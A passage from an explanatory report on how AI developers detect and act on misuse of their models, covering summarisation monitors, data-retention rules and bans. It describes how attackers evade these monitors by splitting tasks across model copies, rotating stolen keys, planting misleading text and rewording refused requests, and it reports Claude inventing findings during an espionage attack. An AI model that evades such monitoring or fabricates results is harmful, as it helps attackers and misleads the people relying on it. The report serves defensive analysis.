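Clio forms groups only from many similar conversations, so it can miss a lone user who makes one catastrophic request. The intruder in the opening example would probably go unnoticed too, because his requests would fall into large groups about networks, passwords, databases and file transfers, all full of similar requests from honest administrators. Clio also excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing, with stated exceptions.

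### Summarising one user's activity

Hierarchical summarisation starts from the user instead of the topic, so it has a better chance of catching the intruder. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) explains how Anthropic applied it to Claude's computer use tool after the October 2024 launch. A model first summarises each exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. This summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result.

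Next, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes possible harms and cites the exchanges that support its conclusions. The model also assigns a harm tier, which determines whether the report goes to a human reviewer. A reviewer who agrees that the report points to a violation reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because a model that is wrong about a user will tend to cite the exchanges that fit its mistake.

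The method suits harms that depend on volume. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A few hundred summaries usually make clear which it is. The model's instructions list known harms and also tell it to flag other plainly harmful behaviour. Anthropic found attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way, though they weren't on the list. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst misuse that Sumers and colleagues had seen by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

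When staff compared summaries with the original exchanges, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether harm had occurred. About 12 of every 300 summaries would therefore be too inaccurate, which is tolerable when a conclusion depends on a pattern, but less so when it depends on one exchange. These percentages also don't measure how much misuse the system finds. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings (recall is the share of real violations caught) but published neither figure. They measured recall against human judgements, so users whom no human reviewed could not count as missed.

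An intruder can weaken the method by using a separate account for each step, so that each report seems to describe an innocent administrator. He can also lie consistently about his job, or he might plant text in his prompts to mislead the summarising model. Anthropic keeps the model's exact instructions secret to make this last tactic harder.

### Comparing an account with its own past

An account's history is especially useful for detecting theft. The insurer's claims assistant from the first section normally sends short questions about policies and hospital bills. Each request includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the insurer's software to the developer. If requests to scan other companies' networks start arriving with that key, an employee may be misusing it or someone may have stolen it.

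Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several such thefts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from their victims' systems and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and rotated among the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

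Rotating among stolen keys works because each owner's traffic changes so little. Suppose a thief has keys from 20 companies that each send 200,000 requests a day. If the thief spreads 10,000 requests a day evenly across them, each company's traffic rises by 0.25%, which is probably less than it normally varies from one weekday to the next. A monitor that counts requests would not detect this. One that compares their subject matter could still work for the insurer, but it would have trouble detecting misuse at a security company whose own staff scan networks all day.

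The method also produces false alarms, because the insurer's traffic will change abruptly when it launches a new product too. And when someone opens an account to commit a crime, there is no earlier legitimate use to compare against.

### Linking accounts and following tips

People who expect to lose an account often open several. Anthropic found one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing false news supporting the Awami League, which was then out of power. The operator used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Because a working process for producing content is harder to replace than an email address, which takes minutes to set up, Anthropic built detections around the operation's behaviour, expecting the operator to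 return.

Investigators can also find links in evidence outside the model. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites shared hosting infrastructure, and their domains were all registered within a ten-week period. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Requests for political articles alone would have been much weaker grounds for connecting the sites.

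A link can also be misleading. Students at one university may share an internet address without knowing each other, and activity on a stolen key points to the victim of the theft. Unauthorised resellers serve many customers through a few accounts, so a single account may contain the work of unrelated people. A shared detail is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak grounds for a ban by itself. Anthropic also describes users who hide links by connecting through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal their location, and registering with foreign phone numbers.

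Developers sometimes first learn of misuse from outside groups. INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a network in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then found a Russian-speaking user in Bangui who was using Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The user also had Claude help score the station's staff on their articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

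Tips give a developer information that its own logs lack. Anthropic can see an influence operation while someone is planning it and writing the material, but cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude. Journalists and social media companies usually see only what appears in public. A tip depends on somebody else noticing the operation first, and technical clues can go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

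### From first signal to bans: the GTG-1002 case

The best-known investigation of this kind concerns a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' systems for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

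The attackers exploited the weakness of checking one exchange at a time. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack, so no copy needed information about the others' tasks.

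Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a vulnerability, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. When the group extracted a database, Claude worked for two to six hours, and an operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing what it had found and deciding what to take.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. It says it did so because the activity was sustained, but doesn't disclose which system flagged it or how long the attackers had been active. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign, using Claude to analyse the large amount of data. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where they considered it appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

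Banning accounts one by one may warn the attackers that someone is watching. But if the investigators had waited until they knew every account, the attackers could have kept using the known ones to steal data. Because intrusions into government agencies were under way, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have justified waiting. Anthropic afterwards improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

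Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or file fingerprints the attackers used, so other companies could not search their own records for signs of the same group. Publishing some of these details might have exposed victims or an investigation, but Anthropic did not give that as a reason. Its September 2026 collection is more useful to defenders because it includes indicators for many cases.

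The best-known figure, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, should also be treated with caution. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. Several operations a second is too fast for a person typing, so the work must have been automated. But an ordinary script can send requests that fast, so speed alone doesn't show how many decisions Claude made. The accounts of Claude choosing which stolen passwords to try and sorting stolen data by intelligence value are better evidence of that, although outsiders cannot see the underlying logs.

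Anthropic reported that during the attack Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results.

### Operations that use several services

An espionage group may do most of its work through one model, but influence operations and scams commonly use services from several companies. Claude could not produce images, so the operator in Bangladesh probably took the image prompts to another developer's model. The operator intended the videos for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic could see the false stories being prepared, the other developer perhaps saw only a series of image requests, and the platforms received the finished videos without the prompts used to make them.

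A larger platform was aimed at voters in Malaysia. Its operators used Claude to build software for managing about 1,000 fake accounts on X, and combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also ran a false news site and generated allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some requests, but the operators reworded them more neutrally and carried on. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it.

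Fraudsters have also exploited the trade in access to AI. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. The developer of the substitute model would see normal-looking requests, and Anthropic might first notice the fraud when someone else used the stolen accounts.

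The amount of text an operation produces is a poor guide to its influence. Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories measure how far content has spread beyond its original community and platform. LKM's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest, and the operation reached only category two. The single account in Bangui reached category four because a radio station broadcast its content every day.

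### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic chose the individual cases it published because they were notable or new. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

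Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Most used the model to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious code or hiding it from security software. The median account holder used 16 techniques. According to the study, that range might once have suggested a well-resourced team.

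Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. They added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that a single zero would not reduce the score to zero. Someone who builds working malware therefore scores above zero even if investigators know of no victim. The score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

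Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, because an attacker inside a victim's network is likely to receive a high rating for impact. Counting techniques would have been a poor way to find the most dangerous user, GTG-1002. It scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Unlike them, it had software that linked the techniques into one largely automatic operation. A monitoring system that looks only for unusual requests, or unusually large numbers of them, could miss such an operation.

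The proportion of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could in fact produce all of it. Suppose that the same mixture of abusive accounts is active in both halves of the year, and that halfway through the developer gets much better at catching the more dangerous ones:

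| | Active in each half | Caught in first half | Caught in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk accounts | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Accounts at medium risk or higher | 300 | 100 | 255 |
| Share at medium risk or higher | 33% | 33% | 56% |

In this invented example, the attackers have not changed, but someone who could see only the banned accounts would see the same figures if they had. Requests for work inside a victim's network became more common while malware development fell by 12%, which is some evidence of a real shift. But a developer that improves its detection of intrusions would also catch more accounts making such requests.

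Anthropic also limited the sample to accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse and that had enough detail to match to the catalogue. The sample may therefore leave out users who asked for one piece of malware and left, and it leaves out anyone Anthropic never detected. Malware was a common purpose among the 832 accounts in the sample, appearing in 560 of them, but these figures can't be used to estimate what share of Claude users write malware or whether that share is growing. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to examine a random sample of all its traffic, which would have to be very large because such misuse is rare.

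### Putting several companies' evidence together

Google has an advantage in investigating such cases because it runs a model and also investigates break-ins for other organisations. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on evidence of how people use Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant can see an attack from the victim's side even if the attacker used another company's model or one running on a private computer.

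Google announced in May that its investigators had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has no fix for yet. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this. Investigators who find finished code usually have to infer how it was written, but if a model wrote it, the model's developer might have the whole conversation.

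Most of the misuse in Google's February edition was less striking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, state-backed groups used AI in late 2025 to write code, gather information on targets and research known vulnerabilities, among other things. Google (2026) had not seen these groups attack leading AI models directly, but it had often dealt with distillation attempts by private companies. It disabled accounts involved in the activity it reported. A later edition, which Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists as "From Prompting to Autonomy", covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools.

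In July 2026, Microsoft's threat team published a report on CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic describes the same method in its account of GTG-20006, a Russian group that broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Anthropic could also describe how the group had used Claude to build its tools and organise what it stole.

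Leading developers have set up a formal channel for such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers threats, worrying capabilities, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. The information must concern something unique to frontier AI. A new jailbreak for biological weapons questions clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a network of fake news sites would, even if its operator used three members' models.

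In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced plans to share warnings through the Forum about Chinese-linked efforts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate here, since each loses if a competitor can cheaply copy its model. They have less to gain from reporting fraud against strangers, especially if doing so reveals that their own safeguards failed.

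Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and argues that a mechanism that tries to do all three may do none well. Another developer needs a description of a new jailbreak quickly and can use it without knowing who was responsible, while an authority investigating a break-in needs names, dates and evidence. Warnings that name a user can also spread mistakes, because several developers might close the accounts of someone whom one of them had wrongly linked to a crime.

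The Forum has only six members, which its executive director listed for a US congressional subcommittee in June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members, so an attacker who loses access to Claude can move to a model whose developer doesn't receive the Forum's warnings. If the attacker moves to a downloaded open-weight model, investigators have to rely on what they find on victims' computers.

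## Keeping or discarding customers' data

Account-level monitoring fails if the developer deletes each exchange as soon as the model has answered. The intruder from the previous section spread his requests over a week, so when the last one arrived, the developer would have no earlier requests to compare it with.

Many customers have good reasons to want that deletion. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold confidential safety reports. Rules often limit who may see such material, and they rarely allow an AI company's staff to see it. Storing the data creates work for customers even if nobody at the supplier reads it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies adding a supplier that stores their data have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and meet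 internal rules on storage and auditing.

Zero data retention (ZDR) settles the conflict in the customer's favour. The developer can still run classifiers on each exchange as it happens, but can't review it later. This exempts some of the busy accounts, where a thief can hide most easily, from later review.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that checking exchanges one at a time was no longer enough for their most capable models, but they disagreed about who should hold the evidence.

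### OpenAI's six API options

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data. Abuse monitoring logs help it enforce its rules. Application state is whatever a feature has to store to work, such as a conversation the user will return to later. A customer can keep its text out of the logs and still leave application state on OpenAI's servers.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI doesn't exclude them from human review. Customers can encrypt application state with their own keys, but not these logs.

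Under **Modified Abuse Monitoring**, OpenAI leaves an approved customer's content out of the logs, and the customer can still use every feature of the API. The insurer could have OpenAI store its customers' conversations so that customers can resume them, without OpenAI keeping a copy for detecting abuse. In return, the insurer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

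Under **Zero Data Retention**, OpenAI excludes content from the logs in the same way, and also overrides any instruction to store responses on its two main text services. Some features still store data. If the insurer uploads its policy handbook to OpenAI's searchable file store, the handbook stays there until the insurer deletes it. OpenAI's servers may also hold an encrypted, numerical form of a prompt for up to 24 hours so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

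**ZDR with Private Safety Processing.** The customer keeps the content in storage it controls, and OpenAI's software analyses related exchanges together. OpenAI's staff can't read the content. The customer has to set up the storage and meet other technical requirements.

**Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.** OpenAI may withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It then keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff may read the logs only if the law requires it. OpenAI used to call this option "Eyes Off". Its terms for the Decisions API, which follow the same policy, allow it to keep flagged content and a sample of other requests.

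Sampling could make patterns much harder to find. If OpenAI kept a random tenth of ordinary requests, it would have about a 5% chance of keeping at least two of the intruder's four. A longer campaign or a larger sample would improve the odds, but the terms don't give the sample's size.

**Safety Retention.** OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's exemption if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep any content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. The intruder might still escape detection, because none of his requests looks suspicious enough to flag. OpenAI must also notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a guilty customer time to move elsewhere.

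| Option | Who stores content for safety checks | Who holds the keys | May OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default logs | OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | No customer-held keys offered | Yes, no exclusion |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Nobody | Not applicable | No |
| ZDR | Nobody | Not applicable | No |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | No |
| Private Retention | OpenAI | Not specified in the API terms | Only if the law requires it |
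| Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged content only | Not specified in the API terms | Yes, flagged content |

Images that may show child abuse are an exception. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and if a classifier detects possible CSAM, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under ZDR. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent CSAM. The exception applies to images, so a written story about abuse wouldn't by itself cause OpenAI to keep a ZDR customer's text.

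A legal duty of confidentiality doesn't always require ZDR. OpenAI offers hospitals and other health organisations a contract addendum that lets them process patients' records even where OpenAI retains data under Private Retention or Safety Retention. A company that wants OpenAI to store its content in Japan or Canada must use Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, so it can't keep the default logging even if it has no objection to it. Customers in Europe can also meet the requirement with Private Retention or Safety Retention.

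### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the objections to it

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it required all prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic said this changed things only for organisations that had zero data retention, whether directly or through a cloud host. It would delete the data automatically after 30 days, except in rare cases where its systems had flagged something or the law required it to keep the data. Flagged exchanges could be kept for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

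Anthropic also offered eligible organisations encryption with their own keys and a log of access to their data. This gave them some control over who could read the data. The main difficulty remained for a bank that has to treat every holder of its data as a new supplier, because Anthropic still held the content.

The change was greatest for customers of Amazon's Bedrock, because until then they could use Claude without their data leaving AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes the new setting, `provider_data_share`, which sent prompts and answers to Anthropic for retention and human review. Customers who refused it couldn't use Fable 5. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Bedrock had lost its neutrality and become a "passthrough" to the developer.

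Microsoft reportedly told its employees that its lawyers were evaluating the retention terms, which effectively restricted internal use of Fable 5 during the review. The worry was that customer data and confidential information would pass through the API. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* linked safety monitoring to a further concern, that governments might see what companies send.

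Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In it, the company predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. It nevertheless called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

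The cases in the previous section give that argument some support. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, so a 30-day record could contain the whole episode, whereas separate checks on each request would miss the sequence. Anthropic also cites thefts of enterprise customers' credentials, but doesn't say in its announcement how many attacks it found through retained data after single-exchange checks had missed them. The GTG-1002 case shows the value of keeping records, but not the need to end ZDR for banks, because investigators mapped that espionage campaign in 2025, before the rule existed.

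Anthropic's willingness to risk losing customers makes its stated motive more believable. The company also says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. But even if the motive is sincere, the developer doesn't necessarily have to hold the data itself, and both companies soon proposed arrangements in which it wouldn't.

### Two ways to check data that the customer holds

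OpenAI published its alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* on August 19, 2026. The paper accepts Anthropic's case for looking across several exchanges. It adds that a long record can also show an agent misbehaving, for example by continuing after its user has told it to stop.

Under Private Safety Processing, a request to the model first passes through the usual checks. The content is kept in encrypted storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, such as a serious cyber risk, and can use these to decide whether to take enforcement action. The customer can investigate using its own records and may send OpenAI evidence to appeal.

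Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, after working with more than 100 customers. They included members of a resilience group for systemically important firms, among them Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America. A customer can store its activity data in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, including offensive cyber or biological work and stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer's own staff for review.

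An EFS customer can choose its own storage, its own keys, fully automated review, or any combination of these. Anthropic staff may therefore still look at flags if a company moves its logs into its own account but doesn't choose fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and moving the data.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* names Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, as one of the customers who helped shape Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In Anthropic's announcement, the bank says it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

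*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet CBINEWS, includes an explanation by analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research of how OpenAI's design differed from Anthropic's original rule. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, according to Gogia, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. As Anthropic announced it, EFS went further than OpenAI's design because the customer both holds the case and receives the alert. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy of the alert.

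### What customer-held keys protect

Customers care greatly about holding the encryption keys, but a key protects only stored data. OpenAI says that in the encryption it already offers, its systems generate a data key that encrypts the content, and a master key in the customer's own key service encrypts that data key. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key but never sees the master key. To read the content, its software needs the customer's service to decrypt the data key, which the customer can refuse.

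A safety check can't work if the customer always refuses access. The software has to compare readable text, or something derived from it, so the developer's program briefly has access to the content. The customer has to trust that this program sends back only a category and a severity. Gogia therefore considers the design feasible but hard to verify. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, so a customer should ask what the system keeps between checks and who holds it.

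Confidential computing is one way to reduce that trust. It runs a program in a protected part of a machine that the operator can't inspect. With remote attestation, the hardware supplies proof of which program is running, so the customer can compare it with a version that outsiders have examined. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that such methods give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy. He leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, so he has a stake in the argument, but he lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

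A developer may, for example, need to update its detection program within hours of learning about a new attack. Waiting for the customer's experts to approve each version would delay the defence, but without that approval the customer is again trusting the developer.

In August, outsiders couldn't assess whether OpenAI had solved any of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical detail wasn't public and that OpenAI planned to release a white paper in September.

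### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both designs work best when the customer is a victim. If someone steals the bank's API key and uses it to attack other companies, the bank's security staff have a strong reason to stop it. They also know much better than a developer would whether one of the bank's own projects explains the traffic.

A dishonest employee is harder to deal with, because much depends on who receives the flag. If a trader at the bank uses the model to write malware, the security team can look up his job, question his manager and check what else he did that day. But an employee on the team that reviews flags can mark his own as harmless. A large bank can send each flag to two departments, but a company of ten people may have only one administrator to receive them.

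The worst case is a customer that is itself the offender, such as a front company for a hacking group. If flags go only to the customer, the hackers learn which activity the system has detected. The announcement of EFS doesn't explain whether Anthropic would also see the flags or what it would do if the customer ignored them, so outsiders can't tell whether EFS would stop a complicit customer.

Anthropic still runs classifiers on each exchange. It also checks whether organisations are eligible before giving them EFS, which should keep out most front companies. That check is weaker against an established firm that later changes hands or decides to misuse the model.

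OpenAI is better placed to act against a guilty customer, because it receives a signal the customer can't suppress by ignoring the alert. But the signal contains very little information. An attacker or a contracted penetration tester might trigger the same severe cyber alert, and OpenAI's staff can't read the exchange to find out which it was. In the earlier example of rare violations, more than half of the flags were false even after two checks. With that error rate, OpenAI would have to risk cutting off an honest company or wait for the customer to explain itself. Repeated alerts help only somewhat, since the same harmless project may trigger the same alert every day.

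The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details of how the system would handle false positives, beyond letting customers investigate and appeal. A customer can appeal by sharing its records, but a dishonest one might alter them first, and whoever controls the storage might delete entries before the software compares them. A developer could guard against this by keeping a hash of each exchange, which would expose a later change without revealing the text. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

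Customer-held storage also makes it harder to compare activity across customers. If the thief in the earlier example has keys from 20 companies and each company holds its own logs, each log contains about a twentieth of the attack, and each security team may see a few odd requests. With its design, OpenAI might notice 20 similar alerts in one week, provided that each fragment is suspicious enough to cause one. EFS could do the same if Anthropic's software compares patterns across customers, but the announcement doesn't describe such comparisons.

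### The same model through a cloud host

A customer that uses Claude through a cloud host also has to work out which company keeps the data. On Bedrock, this changed between June and November. AWS's *Data retention* now describes `provider_data_share`, the setting that caused the June protests, as a legacy mode under which AWS shares nothing with Anthropic. With its replacement, `aws_review`, the content stays within AWS, and AWS staff do the human review that Anthropic requires.

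This addresses the complaint about data leaving AWS. It also prevents Anthropic from using those records to connect activity on Bedrock with activity on its own API, so if an attacker uses both, AWS and Anthropic each hold only part of the evidence.

The table covers Claude's Fable models on three hosts and OpenAI's models on Bedrock. The Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry entries give the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which apply on every platform. The Bedrock entries also draw on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's models on Azure have separate terms.

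| Model and host | What the company keeps | Review | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses, at least 30 days | Automated by default | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | All prompts and responses, at least 30 days | Automated by default | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days, held by AWS | Automated; AWS staff may also review | Temporary ZDR for customers eligible for EFS |
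| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock, except certain open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days, held by AWS | Automated | ZDR for eligible customers |

AWS's pages differ on what its staff may review. The page on abuse detection says that people may review only traffic that a classifier has flagged, but the page on retention says that AWS may review the content of any request to a Fable model. A lawyer advising a bank would be wise to assume that any such request may be reviewed.

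An organisation using Bedrock can block its staff from switching on human review, which makes the Fable models unavailable to them. The setting applies separately in each region. If a customer lets AWS process requests in several regions, AWS stores the retained content wherever it processed the request, which could matter to a European bank that has promised to keep data in Europe. Permission for Fable 5 doesn't cause AWS to retain content from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

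Suspected CSAM is an exception on Bedrock too. AWS may store, review and report a flagged image. For other suspected violations, AWS may email the account's registered address to ask how the customer is using the service, though the person who answers may be the one misusing the model. AWS can suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

### How far the new systems had come by late 2026

OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By November 23, it listed the system among its API options, with a setup guide and a technical white paper, so customers could evidently configure it by then. The terms don't indicate how many had done so. The system is for eligible business and API customers. It doesn't change the data settings of people on free or personal ChatGPT plans, who never had ZDR.

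EFS was further behind. Anthropic had aimed to make it broadly available in the autumn, but was still describing the rollout in the future tense on November 24. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the request form, stated that completing the form didn't guarantee access.

In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR. So from September onward, some of the institutions that had objected most strongly were exempt from the retention that Anthropic had called essential in August. The company may have judged that large, regulated firms with their own security teams posed less risk, but their accounts still lacked the long-term record that Anthropic considers necessary for catching a stolen key.

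The exemption covers customers' internal business applications. The insurer could use it for a tool that helps its staff assess claims, but probably not for the assistant that talks to policyholders, unless Anthropic agreed to separate terms for that product. Anthropic's usage policy, classifiers and enforcement still apply, and the company may withdraw the exemption, for example after misuse.

The exemption on Bedrock was set to end on December 31, 2026. According to AWS, customer-held keys and storage for EFS were still only planned for Bedrock in early November. If these aren't ready when the exemption ends, a bank that can't let AWS keep its data for up to 30 days will have to go back to an older model such as Opus 4.8.

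## Warnings, bans, appeals and reports to the authorities

When a developer finds a likely violation, it may do nothing, warn the user, limit or close the account, or report the user to the authorities. It needs stronger evidence for the more severe responses, because a mistaken report can bring armed police to an innocent person's home, while a mistaken warning takes up a few minutes of the user's time.

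### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after an automated system flags a ChatGPT account or conversation. Trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Context matters because a message such as "I'm going to kill my brother" is less alarming if the brother has just crashed the user's car. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer examination or find a violation. If a violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately.

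For some violations, OpenAI sends a warning first and may deactivate the account if the user doesn't fix the problem in time. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common reasons for warnings, including forbidden content, attempts to get around safety filters, sharing of API keys and abnormal patterns of use.

Anthropic also warns users. For API customers, its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to thresholds for violations across the whole account. The insurer could therefore receive a warning because of what a few customers typed into its claims assistant. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it counts violations or calculates their share of traffic, and the difference matters to large deployers. Suppose one request in 100,000 breaks a rule. The insurer, with 200,000 requests a day, would have about 60 violations a month, while a start-up with 10,000 requests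 a month would have about one a year. Only the insurer would exceed a limit of 50 a month, even though its users break rules at the same rate.

Anthropic can also make its classifiers more sensitive for a user who repeatedly breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* calls these "enhanced safety filters" and says Anthropic may remove them after a period with few or no violations. The user keeps the account, but the filters probably block more of the user's harmless requests. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Without Notice* lists throttling among the penalties in Anthropic's Usage Policy. Throttling limits how much or how fast an account can use a model. It hinders a spammer, who needs thousands of messages, much more than someone who wants a single answer about a poison.

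Some suspensions protect the account's owner. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if it suspects that someone has broken into it. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing.

Developers ban some accounts for reasons other than harmful use. Anthropic bans accounts created in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and OpenAI may deactivate an account whose owner fails to complete an identity or age check. Customers in Italy get 60 days to complete the age check. Developers can also ban users without proof of bad intent. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had banned working scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company didn't name the scientists and couldn't assert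 that they intended harm. It evidently thought the possible harm was large enough to justify the bans, even if the scientists lost a useful tool for legitimate research.

The two developers document the following steps.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
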